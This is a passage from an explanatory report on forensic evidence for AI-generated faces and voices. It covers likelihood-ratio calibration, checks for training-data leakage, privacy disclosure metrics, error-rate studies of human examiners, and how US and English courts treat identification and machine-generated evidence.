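Separate calibrations would remove the shift, but Geradts advises against them because an examiner would have to establish the suspect's ancestry, and the evidence would then depend on a demographic label. An alternative is to adjust each score for how strongly the face resembles a fixed set of 600 other faces. This lowers the scores of faces that resemble many people, so it restores some of the information about typicality that a similarity score leaves out. Using only the 100 closest of the 600 faces halved the differences between groups on synthetic video, but on real surveillance images it gave 4% to 7% of different-person pairs an LR above 1. A simpler version that used all 600 faces worked well on the surveillance images, with a Cllr of 0.020, compared with 0.018 for a calibration trained on those same images. But that collection has only 130 people,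 most of them Croatian, so it can't show whether the adjustment makes LRs fairer.

The same problem would affect an audit for leaked faces. With one calibration for everyone, an auditor would raise too many false alarms about Indian faces and miss more leaks of White faces.

Geradts also tested pairs of synthetic look-alikes. Between 74% and 84% of them received an LR above 1, and 7% to 9% received an LR above 100. If the LRs had been well calibrated for look-alikes, at most 1% could have exceeded 100, but they were calibrated for random pairs of people of the same ancestry and gender. Synthetic look-alikes may resemble each other more than real ones do, so the exact percentages may not apply to real look-alikes. Still, look-alikes are the relevant population when somebody has picked out a generated face because it resembles a real one.

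### Did the generators reproduce a real person?

Geradts plans to release the synthetic images and argues that laboratories can share such faces freely because they don't belong to real people. To check this, the study compared every synthetic passport photograph with 69,719 real faces from FairFace and other sources. The highest similarity score was 0.835. Geradts considered this safe because pairs of passport photographs of the same person scored higher.

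That conclusion doesn't follow. The same-person pairs were synthetic too, and Geradts acknowledges that they lack much of the variation in age and expression found in real photographs, which makes their scores too high. The study doesn't report those scores. Pairs of real photographs of the same person averaged only 0.52 to 0.68 in the tests by Yuan and by Cheng and colleagues. If a generator had learned a real person's face and shown it in a new picture, the score would probably be well below 0.835, so a standard based on synthetic passport pairs would detect little except near-copies.

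The study's other thresholds also support the opposite conclusion. When two synthetic persons scored 0.5 or more against each other, Geradts removed one as a duplicate. By that rule, the synthetic face that scored 0.835 against a real person would count as a duplicate of that person. Real people typically scored only 0.25 to 0.37 against the closest other person.

This doesn't prove a leak. The check involved about 348 million comparisons, so some unusually high scores were likely by chance, though 0.835 would be extreme. Bad images can also produce very high scores. Reviewers working for Dai and colleagues examined pairs scoring above 0.8 and confirmed only seven of the nine they could judge. The scores also have an unexplained inconsistency. Geradts reports that each synthetic person's closest synthetic neighbor scored 0.85 to 0.93, which shouldn't be possible if duplicates scoring above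 0.5 had been removed. Perhaps the figures come from different recognizers or different stages of the work, in which case the 0.835 might not be comparable with the 0.5 either.

Geradts could next look at the pair, report how many synthetic faces scored above 0.5 against a real one, and rescore those with a second recognizer. Even if these checks found no leaked faces, they would cover only the 69,719 faces searched, which are probably a tiny part of the generators' training data. One leaked face among 4,991 would hardly change the findings on calibration, but it would undermine the case for sharing the images freely.

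### Grading a whole system

LRs can also measure how much a system reveals about the people behind its data. *The Privacy ZEBRA* (Nautsch, Patino and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to measure this for voice anonymization, which alters a recording to hide who spoke while keeping the words. An attacker compares the altered recording with a known recording of someone and gets an LR. If the anonymization is perfect, every LR is 1 and the attacker learns nothing about who spoke.

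How much an attacker learns also depends on what the attacker already believed. Empirical cross-entropy (ECE) takes this into account. It is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who starts with a probability π that the speakers are the same and then updates it with the LR:

ECE(π) = π · mean_s[ log₂(1 + (1 − π) / (LR · π)) ] + (1 − π) · mean_d[ log₂(1 + LR · π / (1 − π)) ]

Here mean_s is the average over same-speaker pairs and mean_d is the average over different-speaker pairs. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. At π = 0.5, the formula gives Cllr. Forensic researchers plot the whole curve to see how a method performs at other prior probabilities.

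Nobody knows an attacker's prior probability, so Nautsch and colleagues average over all of them. The expected disclosure is the average reduction in uncertainty:

D = ∫₀¹ [ ECE₀(π) − ECE(π) ] dπ

ECE₀ is the uncertainty when every LR is 1. D is 0 if the attacker learns nothing, and about 0.72 bits if the LRs settle every comparison. The maximum is below 1 bit because an attacker who is already fairly sure has less to learn.

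The calculation uses LRs recalibrated with PAV, which assumes that the attacker calibrates perfectly. For the four invented comparisons, these LRs are 0, 1, 1 and infinity. The LRs of 0 and infinity settle two comparisons completely, while the LRs of 1 give no information about the other two, so D is 0.36 bits, half its maximum.

The second measure is the worst-case disclosure, the LR furthest from 1 in either direction. It would be infinite in the example, but Nautsch and colleagues keep it finite by adding artificial scores at both ends. They also sort the result into categories: A for LRs below 10, B for 10 to 100, C for 100 to 10,000, and so on up to F for a million or more.

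The two baseline systems of the VoicePrivacy 2020 challenge were tested on recordings of female speakers. The first replaces the speaker embedding and resynthesizes the speech, and the second shifts the resonances of the voice.

| Recordings | Expected disclosure (bits) | Worst-case LR | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.58 | About 9,500 | C |
| Shifted resonances | 0.36 | About 3,800 | C |
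| Replaced embedding | 0.11 | About 190 | C |

On average, replacing the embedding removed about four-fifths of the disclosure. But the most exposed comparison still had an LR of about 190, enough to make an attacker who started with even odds more than 99% sure of the answer. The measures differ because the worst case is a single comparison, while the average covers all of them and can look good even if a system fails to hide a few unusual voices. The categories exaggerate this difference somewhat, since category C includes LRs of both 190 and 9,500.

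The worst case also depends on the size of the test. Suppose there are 500 same-speaker and 10,000 different-speaker pairs, and the 50 highest scores all come from same-speaker pairs. Adding one artificial different-speaker score at the top makes the odds there about 50 to 1. The prior odds in the test were 1 to 20, so the LR is about 1,000. A test ten times as large with the same proportions would give an LR of about 10,000, even though the anonymization is no worse.

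Nautsch and colleagues note that they designed the test themselves, whereas a real attacker would choose the most effective one. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023), co-written by two of the researchers behind ZEBRA, Patino and Nicholas Evans, develops this objection for faces and gait. Hanisch and colleagues found that tests of anonymization usually rely on recognizers trained on unaltered data. If a system scrambles the blocks of every image in the same pattern, such a recognizer will fail, but an attacker who knows the pattern can reverse it. They recommend retraining recognizers on altered data and using several of them. The ZEBRA figures come from a single recognizer, so a better attack might reveal more. Hanisch and colleagues also mention a later framework by Noé and colleagues, which combines ZEBRA with a way to compare how well a system hides particular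 speakers.

### Applying ZEBRA to a generator

ZEBRA's two propositions are that two recordings come from the same speaker or from different speakers. For a generator, an auditor could replace these with the propositions that a person's data was or was not in the training data. The test would need people known to be in the training data and similar people known to be absent from it. For each person, the auditor would generate many outputs, take the highest similarity score, and convert it to an LR. The expected disclosure would measure how much the outputs reveal about membership on average, and the worst case would measure the strongest evidence about any one person.

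The measures would need changes too. ZEBRA's worst case includes very low LRs, so the most extreme result might be strong evidence that somebody was not in the data. An auditor looking for leaks would want the highest LR instead. Averaging over all prior probabilities is also a poor fit for a search among thousands of people. If the prior probability is one in 10,000, there are only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty to remove, so such cases barely affect D. Reporting ECE at the prior probability that applies would be better.

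The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of recognizer. If the model had never linked the nurse's face to her name, an audit that prompts only with names would count her as safe even when other prompts reproduce her face.

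## What have error-rate studies of human examiners shown?

An audit for leaked faces usually ends with a person comparing two pictures. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, for example, presented a pair as a leak only when several observers agreed. But observers can agree and still be wrong. To measure how often that happens, researchers have to show people pairs of known origin and count their mistakes. Forensic scientists have done this with fingerprints, faces and bullets.

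### Why PCAST asked for black-box studies

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the FBI made one error in every 11 million cases. It had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of only one mistake. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) points out that this calculation wrongly assumes every mistake came to light, when in real cases usually nobody knows the right answer.

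President Barack Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods in which an examiner compares two samples and judges whether they share a source. Fingerprint examiners had no common rule for this. Some required eight or twelve shared features, and others set no number. Engineers can test each step of an automated method separately, but they can't do that with an examiner's reasoning. PCAST therefore asked for black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many samples of known origin and researchers score only their answers. PCAST argued that without such studies, an examiner's statement that two samples match has no value as evidence.

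PCAST set these conditions for adequate evidence:

- The studies use many examiners, and samples like those in real cases.
- Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the answers.
- The researchers fix the design and analysis in advance.
- The people who run the studies have no stake in the result.
- Other scientists can check the data.
- Separate groups reach similar results.

PCAST found two suitable studies of fingerprints and accepted the method, with warnings about its error rate. It found only one suitable study of firearms and decided that one was not enough. The FBI (2016) replied that PCAST had made up its own criteria and never said how many studies were enough. The second complaint is fair, but it is not a reason to avoid testing examiners.

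### Fingerprints

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports a test in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of fingerprints from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair consisted of a mark like those found at crime scenes and a reference print, which was usually clearer. The researchers made the different-finger pairs hard by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for close look-alikes. An auditor who searches a photo collection for the face closest to a generated one creates the same difficulty.

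The examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of different fingers, or 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of same-finger pairs, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner working independently would probably have caught all six.

Second opinions were less effective against false exclusions. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the same-finger pairs they were shown, including those with marks too poor to compare. If errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair 0.3% of the time (5.3% × 5.3%). Ulery and colleagues estimated a higher rate, 0.85%, because some pairs mislead many examiners. For one distorted print, 15 of 18 examiners gave the wrong answer.

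*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent successor. It tested 156 examiners and used look-alike prints from a newer FBI system. False matches made up 0.2% of responses to pairs from different fingers, and false exclusions made up 4.2% of responses to pairs from the same finger. One examiner made most of the false matches. Again, no two examiners made the same false match, but 15% of the false exclusions were repeated by another examiner.

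The second study that PCAST accepted, from the Miami-Dade police, had a much higher rate of false matches, with 42 in 995 conclusive comparisons (4.2%). Of those 42, 35 seemed to be clerical errors, and without them the rate would be about 0.7%. PCAST kept them in, which seems right, since a clerical error in a real case can also send the wrong person to prison.

### Faces

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) tested 184 people on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The participants included 57 professional face examiners, students, and super-recognizers, who have an unusual natural ability with faces and may have no training. The median AUC (here, the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person pair) was 0.93 for face examiners, 0.83 for super-recognizers and 0.68 for students.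 The best of four algorithms scored 0.96.

Accuracy varied widely among individuals within each group. Averaging several examiners' ratings improved accuracy and reduced this variation. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm worked better than combining two examiners. David White, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2018) that courts commonly hear from just one examiner, which makes the variation a problem.

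Studies haven't settled whether examiners or super-recognizers are more accurate. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognizers scored 97% on a hard matching test, compared with 90% for examiners and 82% for students, but the difference between super-recognizers and examiners could be due to chance. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole of a seven-point scale, while super-recognizers mostly chose the high-confidence answers at either end.

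### Is "inconclusive" a wrong answer?

Examiners can usually decline to decide, and researchers disagree about how to score this. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 same-person and 1,000 different-person pairs of faces (the numbers are invented):

| Pairs | "Same person" | "Different people" | "Inconclusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 700 | 20 | 280 |
| Different people | 10 | 390 | 600 |

These answers give very different error rates:

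| Treatment of "inconclusive" | False matches | False exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10/1,000 = 1% | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| Left out | 10/400 = 2.5% | 20/720 = 2.8% |
| Same as "different people" | 10/1,000 = 1% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Wrong | 610/1,000 = 61% | 300/1,000 = 30% |

A study's error rate can depend heavily on how inconclusive answers are counted. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) had 173 volunteer examiners compare bullets and cartridge cases. For bullets from different guns, the examiners made 20 false matches and 961 correct eliminations, and answered "inconclusive" 1,861 times. The error rate is 0.7% if the inconclusive answers count as correct, 2.0% if they are excluded, and 66% if they count as wrong.

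Monson and colleagues, who work for the FBI, don't count inconclusive answers as errors. These answers make no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so they can't be false. Damage or wear can also leave too few marks to decide, and an examiner who admits this is less dangerous than one who guesses.

Critics reply that a test shouldn't reward people for avoiding the question. In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), the statistician Maria Cuellar compares this to giving a student full marks for answering "inconclusive". Cuellar and other statisticians reviewed the firearms studies in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) and concluded that examiners' error rates remain unknown. She argues that these studies can't rule out a high error rate, not that the true rate is 50% or more.

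PCAST excludes inconclusive answers when calculating error rates, because the evidence used against a defendant is normally a conclusive answer. It gives the example of a hypothetical method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Reporting a 1% error rate for this method would be absurd, because all of its conclusive answers were wrong.

*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) treats inconclusive answers as neither right nor wrong but still informative. The study's 228 examiners answered "inconclusive" for 6.5% of same-gun pairs and 35.9% of different-gun pairs. A possible cause of this difference is that some laboratories forbid examiners to eliminate a gun on microscopic marks alone. The likelihood ratio (LR) of an inconclusive answer is 0.065 / 0.359 = 0.18, so the answer raises the odds that the guns were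 different by a factor of about 5.6. Guyll and colleagues therefore want prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results to the defense.

No single rate can settle this dispute. A rate that leaves out inconclusive answers measures how often examiners err when they reach a conclusion. Including those answers shows how often the method fails to help, but counting them all as errors treats an honest "I can't tell" as equal to a false accusation. Still, the critics are right that 0.7% on its own is misleading. Publishing all the counts, as Monson and Guyll both did, lets readers calculate the rate they need.

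### What a study with no errors shows

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without an error | Upper 95% limit on the true error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

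Even after 300 correct answers in a row, the true error rate could still be about one in 100. PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper limit on the error rate instead of "zero". From the six false matches made by Ulery and colleagues' examiners, PCAST calculated a rate of one in 604 conclusive comparisons, with an upper limit of one in 306.

Error-rate estimates require independent trials, and often the trials aren't independent. In an older British study that PCAST describes, none of 130 fingerprint experts made a false match. But the study had only one pair of prints from different fingers, with a mark from a dimpled beer mug. The result is some evidence of how experts handle that mark, but very little evidence of how they handle others.

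Errors can also cluster in a few examiners. In Monson and colleagues' study, about 80% of examiners made no errors with bullets, while one made four false matches in 18 comparisons. An ordinary calculation that assumes every examiner has the same error rate would put the false match rate between about 0.4% and 1.1%. Monson and colleagues let the rate vary between examiners and got a wider range, 0.3% to 1.4%.

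### Easy pairs, volunteers and missing answers

Random pairs of strangers are easy to tell apart, so a test full of them makes examiners look more accurate than they are. In an Australian study that PCAST reviewed, fingerprint experts made three false matches in 444 comparisons with look-alikes from a database, and none in 444 comparisons with random prints. The difference is in the expected direction but could be chance. Test makers also have a reason to keep tests easy. The president of the leading US proficiency-testing company said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community."

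Both FBI teams answer that they made their tests hard on purpose. Monson and colleagues used consecutively made gun parts and steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and they suggest that error rates in casework may be lower. That is plausible for their study, though casework bullets that have gone through a body and hit a wall are hard to examine in other ways.

Most participants in these studies volunteered, and PCAST notes that better examiners are more likely to volunteer. Ulery and colleagues reply that there is no list of all US fingerprint examiners to sample from at random. Monson and colleagues add that the rules on human research require consent. These are good reasons for using volunteers, but they don't remove the bias. One person can make most of the false matches in a study, so the result depends heavily on whether such people volunteer.

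Volunteers also know that they are taking a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center has tried to avoid this since 2015 by secretly adding mock cases to its firearms examiners' routine work, as Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) describe in *Blind testing in firearms*. Examiners sometimes recognized the mock cases, once because a gun smelled too old. According to Undark, a 2025 analysis led by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had recognized the test. If that holds elsewhere, ordinary studies understate false matches, because examiners answer "inconclusive" in cases they might otherwise get wrong.

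Guyll says problems with the Houston data prevent firm conclusions, and the journal has opened an investigation into the paper. Only three of 11 examiners identified the mock cases in each type of test. The artificial-looking examples may also have been harder to judge, which would produce the same pattern.

Missing answers can also make a measured error rate too low. Hicklin and colleagues assigned 15,600 comparisons and received 14,224 responses, so about 9% are missing. About 1,090 of the missing responses were for different-finger pairs, based on the counts in To and Cuellar (2026), *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. The examiners made roughly 23 false matches on the different-finger pairs they did answer. If they had also falsely matched 2% of the missing ones, the overall false-match rate would have nearly doubled, from 0.2% to 0.36%.

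The effect may be smaller than this. The software didn't let examiners skip any pair, so they couldn't avoid only the hard ones. Monson and colleagues also say that some of their volunteers left because of the workload, before looking at any samples. But people who struggle may be more likely to give up partway through.

### A blind test for leaked faces

People who confirm leaked faces are open to all these errors, and also to seeing similarities that aren't there. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, a man in Oregon, with "100 percent certainty". The mistake happened partly because the examiners, after finding about ten similarities, began to see others that weren't there because Mayfield's print suggested them. A reviewer who sees a generated face beside the closest of 500,000 photographs, and knows that software picked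 it out as a possible leak, is in much the same position.

Dai and colleagues' reviewers checked 100 suspected matches. They confirmed about 40 (ignoring the weighting) and couldn't judge 42. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, the share of true matches could be anywhere from about 40% to 82%, depending on how many of those 42 were real.

A better test would mix suspected leaks with pairs of known origin. For example, it could contain 420 pairs, each with one generated face and one photograph:

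- 60 suspected leaks, each with the closest training photograph.
- 300 look-alike pairs, each with the closest photograph from a collection that the generator never used. The researchers would remove anyone who also appears in the training data, and choose pairs with similarity scores as high as those of the suspected leaks. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes tests that also use face recognition software to find hard look-alikes.
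- 60 planted leaks, from a generator that the researchers deliberately trained to reproduce consenting volunteers.

All the pictures need the same cropping and quality, so that reviewers can't tell the groups apart. Neither the reviewers nor the staff who work with them should know which pairs are suspected or how many there are. Where possible, the pairs should arrive as part of ordinary review work. The Houston lab gave examiners a gift card for spotting a test and charged them a dollar for wrongly flagging a real case as a test. An audit could do the same and report separately on the pairs that reviewers recognized as tests.

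Five reviewers would judge each pair without discussing it. If each reviewer judges 100 pairs, this takes 21 people. They would describe the generated face before seeing the photograph, following the order the FBI Laboratory requires for fingerprints. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as confirmation, such as at least four answers of "same person" and none of "different people". Counting votes loses some of the detail that made averaging work well for Phillips and colleagues, but it keeps reviewers who always sound certain from dominating the result.

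The report should give the number of "same", "different", "inconclusive" and missing answers for each group of pairs. If the reviewers confirm none of the 300 look-alikes, the upper limit on false confirmations is about 1% for pairs of this difficulty. The sample size is 300 rather than 1,500 because the five opinions about each pair aren't independent. Even 300 is slightly too high, since the same 21 people judge all the pairs.

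Suppose the reviewers also confirm 12 of the 60 suspected leaks. At a false confirmation rate of 1%, we would expect fewer than one of the 12 to be a look-alike, so most are probably real leaks. If the reviewers had also confirmed 20% of the known look-alikes, the 12 would be no evidence of leakage. If an auditor used the same panel on 100,000 generated faces, a 1% rate could still produce about 1,000 false confirmations.

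The planted leaks show how many real leaks the reviewers miss, but not how many the software fails to show the reviewers. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner and Neuman, 2021) reports on blind fingerprint tests in Houston. Examiners made no false matches, but when the right person's print was in the database, the search listed it only 41.7% of the time.

All of this measures recognition by strangers. The volunteers behind the planted leaks could also invite friends and relatives to look at generated faces, without names or photographs, and say whether they recognize anyone. These viewers should also see look-alikes of the same volunteer, because people who expect to see a friend may mistake another face for theirs. The researchers should report these results separately, since a sister may recognize a face that strangers call inconclusive, or reject one that they accept.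 Each viewer will know only one or two of the volunteers, so this part of the test will be small and the upper limits on its error rates will be high. When auditors investigate a real suspected leak, such as the nurse's portrait, they should ask the person it may depict before showing the picture to her colleagues.

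## What have courts demanded of identification evidence?

The error rates of human reviewers matter at trial only if the judge lets the jury hear the reviewers' evidence. American judges decide this with one of two main tests. Judges rely on the opinion of scientists in the field under *Frye*, the older test, but must examine the method themselves under *Daubert*.

### From general acceptance to Rule 702

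In the early 1920s James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to testify about a blood pressure test that supposedly detected lies. The trial judge refused. In 1923 the appeals court agreed, holding in *Frye v. United States* that a scientific method must be "sufficiently established to have gained general acceptance in the particular field" to which it belongs. But the court didn't explain who belongs to the field, and practitioners can generally accept a method that nobody has properly tested. California, New York, Illinois and other states still use a version of this standard.

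Federal courts abandoned it in 1993. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye*. Judges now had to check for themselves that expert testimony was relevant and rested on reliable methods. The Court suggested five factors:

- whether scientists can test the method, and have done so
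- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for carrying it out
- whether the field generally accepts it

No single factor is decisive. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including opinions based mainly on experience, and let judges decide which factors suited each case.

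Rule 702 now sets out the requirements. Since December 2023, its text has said that the party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the testimony will help the judge or jury
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

This standard of proof wasn't new, but many courts had let juries hear doubtful testimony and decide how much weight to give it, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. The official note to the 2023 amendment also says that forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and that the judge should receive an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

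The fourth requirement is especially important for similarity scores, because a face recognizer can be reliable on passport photographs and still give a meaningless result for an anime drawing.

### The voiceprint episode

A spectrogram is a picture of how the energy in speech is spread across frequencies over time. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, claimed in *Nature* that people could identify speakers from spectrograms with more than 99% accuracy. He called them "voiceprints", by analogy with fingerprints.

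The examiners in Kersta's experiment were newly trained high school students, who sorted spectrograms of common words spoken by small groups of people. The right speaker was always in the group, so the students never had to consider whether a voice belonged to someone outside it, as a police examiner with one suspect must.

Oscar Tosi and colleagues at Michigan State University published a much larger test in 1972, with 250 speakers and about 35,000 trials. In the trials most like casework, where the recordings came from different days and the right speaker might be missing, examiners made about 6% false identifications and 13% false eliminations. Tosi argued that professionals would do better because they could also listen to the recordings and decline to answer when unsure.

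A federal appeals court rejected voiceprint evidence in *United States v. Addison* (1974), but the highest court in Massachusetts accepted it in *Commonwealth v. Lykus* (1975). In *People v. Kelly* (1976), the California Supreme Court reversed an extortion conviction because the only witness to the general acceptance of voiceprint analysis was a police lieutenant whose career was built on voiceprint work. The court wanted testimony from impartial scientists. California still uses the *Kelly* test for new scientific techniques, so the voice comparison in *Greene v. Google*, which is in a California court, may have to pass it.

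In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences committee, convened at the FBI's request, found that error rates in voiceprint identification varied greatly with the conditions and urged great caution in forensic use. Alaska's highest court nevertheless upheld the use of voiceprint evidence in *State v. Coon* (1999), the same decision in which it adopted the *Daubert* approach. In 2007 the main professional body for forensic speech scientists resolved that the method had no scientific foundation and that examiners should not use it in casework.

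Voiceprints could nominally satisfy several of the *Daubert* factors because scientists had tested them, journals had published the results, and there was an error rate. But the main reported error rate came from an easier task than examiners faced in real cases. The same mismatch can occur when an auditor takes a recognizer's false match rate (FMR) on pairs of real photographs and applies it to a generated face selected by a search.

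### Likelihood ratios in court

In *R v T* (2010), England's Court of Appeal considered a murder conviction that rested partly on a shoe mark. The expert had told the jury that there was "moderate" scientific support for the view that the defendant's Nike trainers had made it. The expert's notes showed how this conclusion came about:

LR = 5 (sole pattern) × 10 (size) × 2 (wear) × 1 (damage) = 100

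The 5 came from an estimate that about one in five shoes the laboratory saw had this pattern. The jury never heard these numbers, and the written report didn't explain them. The court quashed the conviction. It found the data on shoes too uncertain for such a calculation, and said that experts should not use likelihood-ratio formulas outside DNA and perhaps other fields with a firm statistical basis.

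Forensic statisticians protested, and in 2011 Charles Berger, John Buckleton and colleagues replied that the likelihood ratio (LR) is a way of reasoning about evidence and doesn't require a large database. An expert who says "moderate support" without calculating anything must still have some idea of how common the shoes are. That seems right, but the court also had good reason to object to the hidden calculation. A defense lawyer who knew about the figure of 5 could have asked whether shoes that reach a forensic laboratory are typical of shoes in general, which is a question about the relevant population.

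American courts have been much more receptive to LRs for DNA. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), police found a pistol in a chest at the defendant's home. The DNA on it came from three people, and the one suspected to be Gissantaner had left only about 7% of it. The program STRmix calculated that the mixture was 49 million times as probable if Gissantaner had contributed as if he hadn't. A federal appeals court reversed a trial judge's decision to exclude the result.

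The appeals court considered the *Daubert* factors. On error rate, it cited a study that compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix correctly excluded them 99.1% of the time, and most of the false inclusions had low likelihood ratios.

The test with 300,000 people is useful evidence that the program rarely produces a match to the wrong person, but it is far too small to check a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The appeals court treated disagreements about how the laboratory had applied STRmix to such a small share of DNA as mostly a matter for cross-examination. After the 2023 amendment, a judge would have more reason to resolve those disagreements before trial.

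### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, the 2017 paper that objects to splitting Bayes' rule between expert and juror, is by Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at NIST. They point out that the rule describes how one person should update their own beliefs:

juror's posterior odds = juror's LR × juror's prior odds

When an expert reports an LR, the calculation becomes:

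juror's posterior odds = expert's LR × juror's prior odds

Lund and Iyer argue that nothing in Bayesian theory justifies this substitution. In the earlier worked example, a similarity score of 0.35 gave an LR of 40 when the alternative was a stranger and 0.07 when it was a look-alike. An expert who reported only the LR of 40 would have made the most important decision in the case for the jury, which is whether the alternative should be a stranger or a look-alike.

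Simone Gittelson, Charles Berger and colleagues replied in 2018 that experts don't expect jurors to adopt the expert's likelihood ratio (LR) mechanically. Jurors can accept, discount or ignore it, as with any expert opinion, but they can hardly work out their own LR for a DNA mixture. Other statisticians reject Lund and Iyer's proposal to report a range of LRs, arguing that a single LR already reflects the expert's uncertainty.

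Validation answers part of the objection. An LR method may start with personal choices, but if it stays well calibrated on thousands of comparisons like the one in the case, a juror has a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on trusting the expert. Validation doesn't show whether those comparisons are like the case, however. Experts can reasonably disagree about the relevant population for a disputed generated voice, so showing the jury the LR under each plausible choice would help more than arguing over whether an LR can have a range.

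### Access to a face recognizer's error rates

Police have mostly used face recognition to find suspects, not as evidence at trial. Prosecutors then rely on a witness who picks the suspect from a set of photographs, so a court may never hold a *Frye* or *Daubert* hearing on the software.

In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whom police had found with a facial recognition search. The software put one star beside Lynch's picture, but the analyst who ran the search couldn't say how many stars were possible and didn't know how the algorithm worked. The court ruled that Lynch had no right to a new trial over the photographs of other people the search returned, since he hadn't shown that they looked like the person in the disputed pictures.

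A New Jersey appeals court took a different view in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After a robbery, the state's facial recognition search found no match, so detectives sent the image to the New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out of photographs. The court ordered prosecutors to give the defense information about the software and the search, including the algorithm's error rates. It reasoned that the defense couldn't challenge the identification without knowing how reliable the technology was.

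*Arteaga* seems the better decision. A search returns the most similar faces it can find, so an innocent candidate is likely to resemble the culprit, and a witness may make the same mistake as the software. To judge that risk, the defense needs the error rate for the whole search, the size of the database and the list of other candidates. An error rate for single pairs of photographs would be of little help.

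In January 2025, a trial judge in Cleveland suppressed evidence from a search of a murder suspect's home. The police had identified the suspect with Clearview AI, a face-search service, but hadn't disclosed this to the judge who issued the warrant. Clearview's report included a warning that its results were not for use as evidence in court. Prosecutors appealed. The ruling concerned what police must disclose to get a warrant, and it set no standard for the accuracy of face recognition.

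### Machine evidence without an expert

Rule 702 covers experts and the software they rely on. It is less clear what happens when a witness who knows nothing about the software reports its output. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

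The Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same evidence would fall under that rule coming from a witness. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee's examples of AI output include a program's measurement of the similarity between two works of art and a face recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". A voice similarity score from an online service would raise the same problem.

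The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) reports that the committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same function as expert testimony. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) opposed it, arguing that its wording would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. In a hearing packet published by the U.S. Courts (2026), one witness described looking for cases in which someone offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert and finding none by January 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

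Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert to vouch for it. The committee's revised draft covers only AI and requires advance notice to the other side. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

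The draft note lists what a judge should usually consider. Several items resemble the demands of forensic validation:

- whether the training data represents the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the other side has enough information about how it works

A judge should usually find a system's result unreliable if nobody can explain how the system reached it, although validation studies can still show that it is reliable. That exception would matter for face and voice embeddings, because their individual numbers have no simple meaning.

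On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for another round of comments. It wanted technical experts to examine the text first and help decide whether courts needed a rule. In its report for its parent committee's meeting on June 3 and 4, it requested no action on Rule 707. After the May decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

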